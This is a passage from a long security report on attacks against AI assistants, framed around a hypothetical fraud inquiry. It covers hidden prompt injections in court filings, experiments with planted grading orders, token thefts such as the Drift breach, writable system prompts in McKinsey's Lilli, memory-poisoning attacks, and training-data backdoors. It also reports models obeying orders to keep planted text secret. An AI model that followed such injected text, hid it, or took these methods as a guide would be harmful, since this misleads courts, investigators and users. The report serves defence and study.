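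Brazil's labour courts do use such a system, called Galileu, to analyse filings and draft rulings. According to TNOnline's *Advogadas são multadas por tentativa de manipular IA para obter vantagem*, the judgment credits Galileu with raising an alert and blocking the suspicious text. The court then changed the text's colour to make it readable. Sagin credits the judge instead, and warns that, as far as public documents show, Brazilian court systems generally have no automatic filter for hidden text. The two accounts are consistent if Galileu raised the alert and the judge followed it up, as the regional labour tribunal described in Tarde's *Advogadas são condenadas e afastadas após uso de IA em ação judicial*. None of these accounts explains how Galileu recognised the text, so it is hard to guess what else it would catch.

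The instruction had no effect on the case. Galileu did not process it, and the employer never filed a defence, so no assistant could have written a weak one.

The judge relied on the duty of good faith in Brazil's Code of Civil Procedure and on an article that allows a fine of up to 20 per cent of a claim for an act against the dignity of justice. In the passages that Sagin quotes, he held that the offence was complete as soon as the lawyers filed the document, so he did not need to show that the hidden text had any effect. The same article normally leaves it to the bar association to punish lawyers, but the judge decided that this protects lawyers who are defending a client, and that sabotaging the court's tools is not part of a defence. He did not punish the worker, who did not help draft the petition.

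The Pará bar association suspended both lawyers for 30 days, and they said they would appeal. One said she was the other's former partner and had not seen the case file before the judgment.

### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, sued the New York Bariatric Group in Connecticut over alleged privacy violations and discrimination. In late July 2026 he filed papers containing white text in three-point type, according to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*. In that text, he instructed any AI model reviewing the papers to agree with them. The law firm Alston & Bird says he also wanted the model to reverse a clerk's denial of an earlier motion.

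Judge Walter Spader found the hidden text without any software when he noticed odd patches of white space while reading the filings on paper (Bush and Gray, 2026, *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*). Three-point type is too small to read comfortably in any colour, but it still takes up room on the page.

The court ordered Elliott to explain himself and warned him against concealing text. He then hid more text, including a greeting and a link to a cartoon clip, but no further instructions to an AI. He said that the new messages were jokes and that the original text was an audit to find out whether the court was letting AI read his filings.

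The judge did not believe Elliott, whose hidden text asked for a decision in his favour. That request is hard to reconcile with an audit, which needs only a sign that an AI has read the page. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025), a paper on detecting hidden instructions, reports a real example of such an audit in a research preprint. Hidden text meant to catch reviewers using AI asked any AI reviewer to include a certain phrase in its review and change nothing else.

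Spader wrote that his court does not use AI to review filings, so the hidden text affected no ruling. 404 Media gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked it to decide the matter, and ChatGPT ruled against Elliott. When the reporters asked about a prompt injection, its reply was that it had detected one and ignored it. This was a single attempt, and a model's later account is weak evidence of whether it detected the injection at the time.

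Connecticut had recently adopted court rules on AI, but they deal with what a tool produces, such as invented citations, and Elliott had tampered with what a tool would read. Spader therefore relied on older principles: the good faith that everyone who signs a filing certifies, the duty of candour, and the court's inherent authority over its own proceedings. He compared the hidden text to an ex parte communication, a private message to the judge that the other side can neither see nor answer. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes him as saying the wrong lay "in the attempt", which is similar to the Brazilian judge's reasoning.

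Spader cited the Brazilian ruling, which he had read in a translation by Google's Gemini. The ruling quotes the lawyers' hidden command, so even a judge writing against prompt injection had given an AI assistant a document that contained one.

He let the lawsuit continue but revoked Elliott's permission to file electronically, so Elliott must now file on paper. Alston & Bird consider this restriction fitting because hidden text is a digital trick. Elliott objected, telling 404 Media that the clerk scans paper filings and that pale grey letters might survive. His objection has a little merit, because Murray found that OCR could read nearly white letters on a white background that people could not see. But printing and scanning would probably remove most of them.

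Bush and Gray believe this is the first American decision to punish a prompt injection aimed at a court. Brazilian courts have issued more such decisions. In June, a judge in the state of Paraíba fined a lawyer 32,800 reais for hidden commands, according to *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos* (PB Agora, 2026). *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection* (Maia, 2026) reported on 1 October that a Supreme Court justice had fined a lawyer 5,000 reais for prompt injection. That lawyer was defending a man accused over the attacks of 8 January 2023 on Brazil's government buildings. Courts can punish only the hidden text they find, so these cases do not show how much goes unnoticed.

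### When the other side supplies the documents

In many lawsuits, each side has to give the other its relevant documents, often thousands of them. Law firms use AI assistants to sort these files, pick out the important ones and summarise them. Spader also warned lawyers that an opponent's documents, a witness statement or an expert report could contain hidden instructions. The line in the Parauapebas petition was probably this kind of attack, since it was best suited to an AI tool used by the other side.

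Suppose the manufacturer sues the haulier, whose firm hands over 5,000 files. The manufacturer's lawyers ask their assistant which ones concern the disputed invoices. A planted line could make the assistant mark an incriminating file as irrelevant. A judge has to read a motion anyway and may notice white space on the page, as Spader did. But in document review, the lawyers use the assistant to decide which files nobody needs to read, so they may never see a file it wrongly rejects.

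If the haulier added the line to an old business record, he would run a greater risk than Elliott did, because that would be tampering with evidence. But he could have put it there when the document was new, as a suspect can put one on his own phone. The line might also come from somebody outside the lawsuit whose email is among the files.

Bush and Gray argue that lawyers who fail to screen such material may fall short of their professional duty of competence. Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight* recommends checking the extracted text and metadata of anything the other side supplies. Sagin's method is to copy all the text in a PDF and paste it into a plain text editor, where white text becomes visible. He estimates that this takes five seconds. At that rate, 5,000 files would take about seven hours, plus the time needed to read the extracted text.

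### How often such text works

Grading a paper resembles judging a motion, because the model reads a document whose author wants a favourable verdict. *This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Wharton business school, tested whether planted text could raise the grades of 72 student papers and 72 longer research papers. Each model gave a paper a total score out of ten, based on five criteria such as structure and use of evidence.

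The researchers planted either a single sentence ordering the model to ignore earlier instructions and give full marks, or a long paragraph claiming absolute authority over all other instructions. They put this text at the beginning, middle or end of the paper, and also had the models grade the papers without it. They repeated each combination ten times, for a total of about 40,000 gradings.

The planted text raised the scores GPT-4o mini gave by nearly 20 percentage points on average, or about two points out of ten. Scores from three larger and newer models, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, rose by only 2.6 percentage points on average. Gemini 3 Pro accounted for most of the danger among these three. The long paragraph raised its scores by more than ten percentage points when placed at the beginning or in the middle of the longer papers, but had no effect at the end. Sagin reports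 that in January 2026 the Mato Grosso state court's assistant could switch between several models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3, so its resistance to hidden text may have depended on which one was in use.

Pandey and Bhujang tested the same model, GPT-4o mini, on security logs, where direct orders never made it label an attack as benign. Raising a grade by a point or two, though, is a smaller change than switching a label from attack to benign. The long paragraph also claimed authority, which made it more like the false approvals that did work on the logs.

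The models almost never mentioned the planted text, even when they resisted it. The three newer models mentioned it in 1.4 per cent of trials, and GPT-4o mini never did. Claude Opus 4.5, whose grades hardly changed, mentioned it in 0.1 per cent. A law firm whose assistant behaved like this would get a sound summary but would not learn that the other side had tried to distort it.

The newer models mentioned the long paragraph, which ended with an order not to mention it, less often than the single sentence (0.6 per cent against 2.3). They may have refused to give full marks but still obeyed the order to keep quiet. The experiment did not separate the effect of that order from the effects of other differences between the two texts.

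Wanjura and colleagues used simple, undisguised orders and did not refine them against each model, whereas Tenet did refine one of its attacks this way. They also measured grades, but Pandey and Bhujang found summaries easier to corrupt than labels. The newer models' resistance is encouraging, but a lawyer cannot assume that it will extend to summarizing a contract.

Studies of AI systems that review code have produced conflicting results. The planted comments in Thornton's study did not significantly change the verdicts of eight models, but *ALIBI* (2026) reports that models looking for security flaws are highly vulnerable to comments tailored to the code. The difference may be partly due to how well the comments fit the code. A litigant who understands the dispute is in a good position to tailor hidden text to it.

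### Comparing the file with the page

Since models rarely report planted text, a law firm needs another way to find it. Murray's program, PhantomLint, compares what a file contains with what a reader can see. It divides a PDF or web page into blocks of text and checks each block against ten suspicious phrases, such as a request for a positive review. It compares meanings as well as exact words, so it can catch some rewordings. When a block looks suspicious, the program makes an image of that part of the page and reads it with OCR. If the suspicious words are in the file but not in the image, the program reports them as hidden.

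The comparison works however the author hid the text, because the file still contains words that are missing from the image. The author might use white letters, tiny type, text underneath a picture or beyond the edge of the page, or a font that draws every letter as a blank. Bush and Gray point out that some hidden text is legitimate, such as the invisible layer that makes a scanned page searchable. PhantomLint should pass most of these layers, because they repeat what the page shows.

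Murray made 26 test documents that hid instructions in various ways and collected 113 real ones, mostly CVs and research preprints. PhantomLint found the hidden instructions in all of them. It also raised three false alarms when he ran it on the 3,257 papers accepted by a large machine learning conference in 2025, a rate of about 0.09 per cent. On his laptop, it averaged 44 seconds per document in the real collection and 68 seconds per conference paper. At those speeds, 5,000 files would take between two and a half and four days, or less on several computers.

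A law firm would probably get worse results. Murray found the real examples by searching the web for well-known injection phrases, several of which are also on the program's list, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the program would catch unusual wording. The list was written for job applications and peer review, so a firm would have to add phrases that suit a lawsuit. All three false alarms came from OCR errors on foreign letters or very small print, and old scanned invoices would contain far more of both than conference papers.

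PhantomLint found no hidden prompts in the conference papers, although Murray had chosen them because the organisers reported such prompts in accepted papers. The program may have missed the prompts, or the authors may have removed them before publication.

PhantomLint also ignores instructions that are visible on the page. Murray designed it that way so that it would not flag every article about prompt injection, including his own. But the haulier does not need to hide his instruction if no person opens the file. He could put it in ordinary black type on page 40 of a maintenance manual, and PhantomLint would not flag it.

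## Stolen access tokens in the Salesloft Drift breach

A thief who has an AI assistant's access tokens can go straight to the records, whereas planted text works only if a model reads it and follows it. In August 2025, criminals used stolen tokens from Drift, an AI chatbot for business websites, to copy records from its customers' Salesforce systems. None of the published accounts mentions any attempt to deceive Drift's model.

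Salesloft, a sales software company, had bought the chatbot Drift the year before, according to The Record. Companies use Drift to answer visitors to their websites, and many had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records and support requests. Drift was not built for investigators, but like an investigator's AI assistant, it held tokens that gave access to other people's confidential records. Salesloft stored these tokens for its customers.

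### Why a login code does not stop a stolen token

To connect Drift to Salesforce, an administrator logs in to Salesforce with a password and perhaps a code sent to a phone, then approves the permissions Drift requests. Salesforce then issues Drift an access token. Drift attaches the token to each later request, and Salesforce answers as long as the token is valid. This process follows OAuth, a common standard for connecting programs to accounts without sharing passwords.

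Salesforce asks for the code only when someone logs in, to verify their identity. A chatbot can't enter a code from somebody's phone each time it looks up a record, so the token has to work without one. When a thief uses the token, Salesforce doesn't send a new code either, and the administrator notices nothing.

Changing the password may not help either. *The modern attack chain* (2026), an opinion article from Help Net Security, warns that these tokens survive password resets. Many access tokens last only an hour or so, so the article goes too far when it also claims that they don't expire. However, the program often also holds a refresh token, which it can exchange for a new access token when the old one expires. A thief who takes both can keep renewing the access.

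AI products tend to collect powerful tokens. *Vercel, Context.ai and the OAuth hoarding problem*, an article by the vendor Arcade, explains that agent makers often don't know in advance which tools a user will need, so they ask for broad permissions. They also store the refresh tokens on their own servers so the agent can work while the user is away. One break-in at the maker can then expose many customers.

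### From Salesloft's code to its customers' records

Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, to investigate the breach. According to the summary of the investigation in Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the intrusion began on 22 March 2025. From March to June, the attacker had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service where developers store program code. The attacker downloaded code, added a guest user and searched for stored passwords and keys.

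The attacker then entered Drift's systems at Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider, and took the customers' tokens. Salesloft gives no date for this theft. In September 2025, CyberScoop noted that the company had not explained how the attacker got into GitHub.

The thefts from customers began on 8 August and continued until at least 18 August, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, a report by Google's threat intelligence group (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). On 9 August, the attacker also used tokens from Drift's email feature to read mail in a very small number of Google accounts.

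Cloudflare, whose firewall logs later featured in Tenet's Ghostjacking demonstration, was one of the victims. According to its timeline (Cloudflare, 2025), the attacker logged in to its Salesforce system at 22:14 on 12 August and listed the kinds of record there. Over the next two days, the attacker looked at how Cloudflare structures its support cases, counted its accounts and users, and checked how many requests Salesforce would accept. Cloudflare believes the attacker checked the request limit to avoid detection.

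After a pause of nearly 48 hours, the attacker returned on 16 August to count the support cases. The next morning, the attacker logged in from a new address and used Salesforce's bulk export function to copy the text of the cases in just over three minutes. The attacker then deleted the export job, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs.

Support cases are valuable to a thief because customers paste logs, passwords and keys into them when asking for help. The attacker searched the stolen data for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service, and Larsen and colleagues believe that such credentials were the main target. Cloudflare searched its stolen cases and found 104 tokens for its services. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity involving them.

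The attacker seems to have tried to use such finds. On 9 August, three days before entering Cloudflare's Salesforce system, the attacker tested a token belonging to a Cloudflare customer. The token was invalid. Cloudflare doesn't know where it came from, but it may have come from another Drift customer's records. Help Net Security's *Zscaler, Palo Alto Networks, SpyCloud among the affected by Salesloft breach* reports that in at least one case the attacker tried to open cloud storage, probably after finding its name in stolen Salesforce data.

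### Discovery, and the number of victims

On 20 August, Salesloft announced that it had detected a security problem and joined Salesforce in cancelling all of Drift's Salesforce tokens. It wrongly told customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce that they were unaffected. Sophos' *Advisory* (2025) reports that Salesloft confirmed a week later that every Drift connection could be affected. Google confirmed the theft of the email tokens on 28 August. Cloudflare learned that it was a victim on 23 August, six days after the export.

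CyberScoop reported Google's estimate that more than 700 organisations were "potentially impacted", though some later reports dropped "potentially". By early September, 22 companies had publicly confirmed that the breach affected them, according to The Hacker News (2025). The true number of data thefts probably lies between the two figures, since a company may have had a token stolen but no data, and not every victim makes an announcement. The effects also differed between companies. Elastic, a software company, found that its Salesforce system was untouched but that the email feature had exposed one employee's account.

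CyberScoop also reports that one victim may no longer have been a Drift customer, though Mandiant had not confirmed this. A company that stops using a product can easily forget to cancel the product's access token.

### Why the theft looked like Drift's own activity

Drift normally read Salesforce records through its own Salesforce account. The attacker's requests carried a genuine Drift token and came through the same account, so checking the token alone would have revealed nothing wrong. Arcade describes a stolen token as "indistinguishable from a legitimate session".

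The stolen token was genuine, but the attacker's requests differed from Drift's in other ways. Salesloft says that Drift's genuine traffic comes only from a known set of internet addresses. The attacker used rented cloud servers and Tor, a network that hides a user's address. The requests also carried the names of programs that Google lists as signs of this attack. A company that accepted Drift's token only from Drift's addresses would have blocked these requests, though perhaps not requests sent from Drift's own servers.

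Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, saw failed attempts to use a stolen Drift token on its Salesforce system, according to The Record.

### An OpenClaw assistant's keys and memory

In February 2026, the security company Hudson Rock reported a theft from a single user of OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers. OpenClaw can read local files, run commands and use the owner's email. The thief used an infostealer, ordinary malware that copies passwords and other valuable files from an infected computer. The malware searched for sensitive file types and folder names, and OpenClaw's folder matched, so the attack apparently wasn't aimed at OpenClaw in particular.

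The stolen files included a gateway token, which controls access to the agent. An attacker with the token could send requests that appeared to come from the owner's software. The attacker could connect to the agent from elsewhere only if the owner's computer accepted outside connections, which many home and office networks block. Hudson Rock does not report that anyone used the token.

The malware also took a private cryptographic key that identified the owner's device, along with the agent's standing instructions and memory files. Hudson Rock expects such memory files to contain private messages and daily activities. A Drift token let a thief read a company's records, but an investigator's memory files could also reveal which records the assistant had found important. The thief would still have those notes even if the investigator cancelled every token immediately.

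Hudson Rock's article also includes a risk assessment by its own AI system, which describes how the stolen files could lead to a "total compromise" of the victim's digital identity. This assessment is a vendor's projection, not an account of what happened to the victim.

Researchers had also found that a malicious link could make OpenClaw send the same token to an attacker's server. Because OpenClaw can run commands, SonicWall considers the token equivalent to full control of the computer. The developers fixed this flaw shortly before its disclosure on 3 February, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*. The fix would not have stopped an infostealer, which copies the token from the disk.

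### Further thefts in 2026

A breach at Context.ai, which makes AI office tools, combined both kinds of theft. It began with an infostealer at Context.ai in about February 2026, according to Trend Micro, and ended with customers' data exposed at Vercel, which hosts websites. Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026) reports that Context.ai believes the attacker took some of its users' OAuth tokens and used one to enter Vercel's Google accounts.

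A Vercel employee had signed up for Context.ai's consumer product with a work account and approved "Allow All" permissions, according to Field Effect. Vercel itself was not a Context.ai customer. An investigator who tries a new assistant on a work mailbox could create the same opening, and the security team might not know that the access token exists.

In May, an attacker broke into Composio, a platform that connects AI agents to other services and stores the tokens for them. Composio (2026) lists 5,001 exposed GitHub connections and 12 exposed Gmail connections, together about 0.3 per cent of its active connections. The attacker probably also had access to 5,241 of the keys customers use to reach Composio itself. The attacker got in by abusing an internal AI tool that monitored Composio's systems, but Composio does not say whether this involved deceiving a model.

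Composio also found that the attacker had used some employees' Gmail tokens to get into other systems that let people log in through an emailed link. An attacker with a stolen mail token can therefore get past a login check on a different account if the link or code for that account arrives by email.

Cancelling the tokens took days, and Composio puts the share it could not cancel at under 5 per cent. It warns that deleting a connection on its platform does not guarantee that the other service will stop accepting the token. Some of the people affected had no direct dealings with Composio. They were customers of Hyperagent, which used Composio to connect its own product to outside data (Hyperagent, *Composio Security Incident*, 2026).

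The breach most similar to Drift happened in June at Klue, a market intelligence platform connected to its customers' Salesforce systems. The attacker stole tokens that Klue held for many customers, including the password manager LastPass and several security companies. According to Help Net Security's *LastPass customer data exposed through Klue supply chain attack* (2026), Klue traced the break-in to a credential that was created for a small pilot project in 2022 and was still active four years later.

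Some thieves want the AI service more than the data. In October, attackers took keys for AI models from OpenCode, a coding tool, and users reported unauthorised charges, the largest more than $1,000 (Global Security Mag, *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges*, 2026). Thefts of AI tokens were continuing in November, according to Arghire's *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (2026).

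### What the fraud assistant's tokens would open

In the fraud inquiry, a thief with a stolen token could query the mail server directly, so the manufacturer's block on outgoing messages and web requests would not stop them. The system prompt's instruction to keep the inquiry confidential would have no effect either, because the thief's queries would not go through a model.

The table shows what a thief could do with each token if the company had granted broad permissions, and what a narrower token would allow.

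| Token for | With broad permissions | With narrow permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Mail server | Read every connected mailbox, including new mail about the inquiry | Read only the 5,000 copied emails |
| Accounting system | Read all payments and release those to the haulier | Read payments to the trucking firm |
| Case folder | Read legal advice, interview notes and the whistleblower's name in any inquiry | Read selected files from one inquiry |
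| The assistant itself | Ask it questions and read its memory | Ask questions from the investigator's computer only |

Narrow permissions limited the loss from Drift's email feature. Google says the attacker could reach only the accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift. But the narrow token for the mail server still gives access to all the evidence the assistant needs. The emails may also contain passwords, as Cloudflare's support cases did, so the investigator should search them for credentials and have the owners replace any that still work.

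Short-lived tokens give a thief less time, unless the thief also has the refresh token. The attacker could still have exported Cloudflare's data with a short-lived token if it was valid for the three minutes the export took. After the breach, Cloudflare began replacing the secrets for its connected services every week. That is much better than leaving one in place for four years, but a week is still plenty of time to copy a mailbox. For an investigation, the company should also set every token to expire when the inquiry closes, so that nobody has to remember to cancel it.

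Alerts on bulk reading are harder to use with an investigative assistant than with a chatbot. It is unusual for a chatbot to export every support case, but the fraud assistant is supposed to read all 5,000 emails. Help Net Security's article on the modern attack chain points out that AI agents now routinely do what an attacker with a stolen token does, such as reading through mail and files. The company could instead compare the mail server's log with the assistant's own record of its work, and raise an alert if someone read emails the assistant had not requested.

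An alert also has to come early enough for someone to act on it. Most people can't react within three minutes, so the mail server should stop an unexpected export automatically. At Cloudflare, the first login from an unfamiliar address came four and a half days before the export, and an alert then would have given the security team time to cancel the token.

Cloudflare therefore recommends accepting tokens only from approved IP addresses and binding each session so that a copied token does not work elsewhere. Address limits can lock out legitimate users. After Composio imposed them, valid keys stopped working for customers whose addresses had changed. Binding a token to a cryptographic key helps only if the thief cannot copy the key too, and the malware on the OpenClaw user's computer took both. A key held in a security chip that does not release it would be much harder to steal, although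 malware on the same computer might still use it there.

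## Altered instructions, memory and training data

An intruder can change something that an assistant relies on in every later conversation, such as its system prompt, its memory or the model. Investigators may then get wrong answers long after the intruder has gone, even if nobody has altered the evidence. The thieves in the Drift breach copied records but are not reported to have altered the chatbot.

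### The break-in to McKinsey's Lilli

The consulting firm McKinsey launched Lilli, an AI assistant for its staff, in 2023. Lilli searches more than 100,000 internal documents, and consultants use it to discuss strategy and client work. On 9 March 2026, CodeWall, a company that sells automated security testing, published *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, which reports that its AI agent got into Lilli's live database within two hours, without a password. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, said he was its only employee, according to the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*. He told The Stack, a technology news site, that the attack used $20 worth of AI processing.

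The agent started with Lilli's endpoints, the addresses at which a web application accepts requests from other software. McKinsey had left the documentation for more than 200 of them open to the public, and 22 did not require a login. One of those 22 saved users' searches in the database.

Each search arrived as a set of field names and values. A field might be called "query", with the consultant's text as its value. Lilli's developers had protected the values with parameterised queries, the standard defence against SQL injection. But the software copied the field names straight into the database command, and an outsider could send his own. The error messages repeated these names, which showed the agent that its text was reaching the command. It tried different text, learned more about the command from each error, and was receiving real data after fifteen attempts.

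D'Angelo points out in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that parameterised queries do not protect field names in the same way as values. A developer can close the gap by having the software accept only the names it expects. Engineers therefore knew how to fix this kind of injection, unlike the prompt injection David C wrote about. Price says that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers nevertheless missed the flaw for more than two years.

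CodeWall says the agent could read 46.5 million chat messages, the names of 728,000 files, 57,000 user accounts and 3.68 million passages from the documents Lilli searches. A second flaw let the agent read employees' search histories, because the software did not check whether the person requesting a record was allowed to see it. In the fraud inquiry, the haulier would learn a lot from the investigator's searches alone, since they would contain his name.

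These figures are a vendor's claims. CodeWall did not publish the requests its agent sent, so outsiders cannot check the counts, as D'Angelo notes. McKinsey (2026) confirmed a vulnerability and said it had fixed it within hours. Its investigation, with help from a forensics firm, found no evidence that CodeWall or anyone else had accessed clients' confidential information. A person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times that the files themselves were in separate storage and "never at risk".

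The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because CodeWall lists what its agent could have read, while McKinsey's denial concerns what somebody did read. CodeWall says it looked at only as much as it needed to confirm each flaw. Price told The Stack that McKinsey's security team had proofread and amended his report before he published it. If so, the company had a chance to object to the main claims, though it has not endorsed the numbers.

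### Changing the answers for every user

Lilli's system prompts were in the same database. CodeWall claims that its agent could write to this database as well as read it, and that an intruder could have rewritten the prompts with a single command.

McKinsey confirmed the flaw, but nobody has shown that it could be used to change a prompt. CodeWall does not report making even a harmless test change. Whether the command would have worked depends on details CodeWall has not published, such as whether the account Lilli used to save searches could also edit prompts.

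An edit to the system prompt would have been serious, because it would have carried the operator's authority and needed no disguise. Someone could, for example, add a rule to the manufacturer's system prompt that an invoice counts as approved unless a director rejected it in writing. The rule sounds like ordinary company policy, but it would clear most invoices from the haulier and from other suppliers in other inquiries.

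CodeWall suggests that an intruder could also have removed Lilli's safety instructions, or made it put confidential details into answers that consultants might paste into documents for clients. The agent found 95 sets of prompts and settings, so reaching all of McKinsey's staff might have meant changing many of them, which a program could do easily.

D'Angelo points out that an intruder can edit the settings that decide which documents the assistant retrieves, as well as the prompts, if the same database holds both. The intruder could then keep the accountant's objection from reaching the model, and the manufacturer would still find the system prompt intact if it checked.

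CodeWall's claim that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail" is too strong, because a company can have its database record every change and can keep old versions of its prompts. CodeWall's more modest claim, that companies rarely do this, may well be right. McKinsey's statement covers access to client data and does not mention the prompts, so the public does not know whether the company could have detected edits to them during those two years.

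### False notes in an assistant's memory

An outsider who cannot reach the database may be able to get the assistant to save a false note in its memory, and the note would then affect a later session.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested an attack they call GhostWriter. In one scenario, the attacker sends the user an email claiming that a colleague has a new address. The agent that handles the user's inbox reads the email and saves the address in its memory. When the user later asks it to write to the colleague, the agent uses the saved address and sends the message to the attacker.

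The attacker can only send emails and calendar invitations. He cannot see the agent's memory or choose what the user will ask, so the false note has to resemble a likely request closely enough for the agent to retrieve it. The researchers propose that he sort a public collection of office emails by topic, pick the topic nearest to the request he expects, and reword his message until a program rates the two as similar. Aim Labs used headings to solve the same problem with Copilot. In the GhostWriter tests, the attacker's program measured similarity with a different model from the agents', so he did not need to know which one they used.

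The researchers adapted five existing memory systems to work as office assistants, ran each with four language models, and filled their memories with a simulated working week. They then tried 16 attacks, five times each. The agents saved the planted text in about 98 per cent of trials, and it later changed their behaviour at an average rate of about 60 per cent. The lowest rate for any combination of memory system and model was 28 per cent, for an agent that stored records of past tasks and used them as examples rather than as facts.

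A standard prompt injection from an existing set of tests did much worse, and almost always failed against three of the five memory systems. It gave the model an order, whereas much of GhostWriter's text only stated a false fact or made a polite request. When Torres and colleagues asked GPT-5.4-mini to look for prompt injections, it caught 85 per cent of the planted texts that gave orders but only 6 per cent of those that didn't. A filter trained to detect prompt injections caught none of either kind.

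The polite versions seldom made an agent exceed limits that the user had set, such as a rule never to send an email without review, because the agent could treat a polite request as optional. This gives an investigator little protection against false findings, because an agent can report them without breaking such a rule.

All of this took place in a simulated office. The four models were small or inexpensive, and the researchers had to adapt the memory systems because they could find none built for this job. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about any particular product. But a more capable assistant will not necessarily be safer. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, had the lowest rates overall, and in one combination this was partly because it struggled to carry out the user's request.

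In many company inquiries the suspect is an insider, who can write more convincing text than a stranger because he knows the names of colleagues and projects. The purchasing manager would know who works in internal audit and when they last reviewed his department, so he could write an email saying that they had cleared the haulier.

Much then depends on how the assistant words its note. "The purchasing manager says that internal audit cleared the haulier" is accurate, and the investigator could follow it up. But an agent that condenses emails into short facts can easily drop the attribution and write "Internal audit cleared the haulier", which is a false finding.

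Torres and colleagues built a defence that tracks where a note came from. Before the agent saves anything, a second model scores it on factors such as its source, whether it contradicts earlier notes and whether it could change the agent's behaviour. Another check removes suspicious notes when the agent retrieves them. With both checks at their strictest, the average success rate of attacks fell below 12 per cent on three of the models and to 20 per cent on Llama, and the agents did their ordinary work almost as well as before. The researchers did not test the defence against attackers who knew about it.

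Some loss of usefulness may be hard to avoid in other systems. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a systematic study of such attacks, reports that agents do better on long tasks when they save and retrieve notes readily, but that this also gives an attacker more opportunities. Investigators would especially want an assistant to remember things during long inquiries.

### "Summarize with AI" buttons

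Ordinary businesses have already tried to plant notes in people's assistants. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported finding 50 different examples from 31 companies over 60 days of reviewing links to AI assistants in email traffic. The companies worked in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services.

Many websites now have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. On these companies' sites, the request asked for a summary of the page and also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source, or to recommend it in future. The visitor sees the summary and may not notice the added instruction. As with CoSnitch, the assistant receives the outsider's words as the user's own request.

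Microsoft says that every example came from a real business and none from criminals. One of the 31 companies was a security vendor. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools for adding such buttons to a website. The tools' makers advertise them as a way to get cited more often by AI.

These were real attempts, but it is unclear how many succeeded. Microsoft counted the links but did not report how many people clicked them or how many assistants saved the instruction. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours previously reported in Copilot no longer occurred when the company tested them.

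The same button could carry a note about a person or a trucking firm, which could do more harm to a fraud inquiry than a preference for one supplier of sales software. An investigator researching the firm will probably visit its website and may well want a summary of it.

### Poisoned training data

Finally, an outsider can change the model itself. Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web. Anyone can publish a web page, so an attacker could write pages that plant a backdoor in the model.

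Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training text, which would make large models very hard to attack. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They gave larger models proportionally more text, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much as the smallest.

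The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. Each began with an extract from a normal document, followed by an invented trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments. If the attack worked, the model would produce gibberish after the trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

A hundred documents were not enough, but 250, which anyone can write, worked at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. Some earlier research had assumed a share of 0.1 per cent, or about 155,000 documents of the same length for that model.

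This does not show that subtler sabotage is as easy. The model only has to link one phrase to random output to produce gibberish, but to protect the haulier it would have to identify evidence against him and write a believable summary that left it out. Anthropic says in its account of the study that it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more complex behaviour, and that earlier research found it harder to make a model write insecure code or drop its safety rules. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also warns that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

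A suspect who knew of such a trigger could still disrupt an inquiry by putting it in his emails, because the assistant might produce gibberish whenever it read them. The investigator would at least notice, as they would if the planted text made an AI refuse to analyse malware.

The attacker also has to get the documents into the training text, and their effect has to survive the further training developers use to make the model helpful and safe. Anthropic considers getting the documents in the main obstacle, since an attacker who could be sure of getting one page in could simply make that page longer. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor would survive the further training. In a related experiment, they made a model switch from English to German in response to a trigger, and the effect slowly weakened as they continued training the model on clean text.

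*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, a follow-up from October 2026, dealt with part of that question by testing backdoors in models that turn plain requests into computer commands. The backdoors persisted through three kinds of later training, and the attack succeeded more often in larger models. Without the trigger, the planted output appeared in at most 0.06 per cent of answers. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, averaging 58.5 per cent against 58.3 at one model size, so a company that tried out such a model before buying it would see nothing wrong.

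But 0.1 per cent of those models' training data was poisoned, roughly 600 times the share that 250 documents made up for the largest model in the earlier study. Even together, the two results do not show that a few hundred web pages can plant a lasting backdoor in an investigator's agent.

Attackers may have an easier opportunity when an organisation fine-tunes a model, which means training it further on the organisation's own examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo on data that included some examples teaching them to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000. A police force that trains an assistant on old case reports should know who can add to those reports.

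### Finding the change and undoing it

Memory poisoning needs the least access, since an email may be enough, but it usually affects only the users who share that memory. An edited system prompt can affect a whole organisation, and a poisoned model can affect every customer who uses it. The table compares the three attacks.

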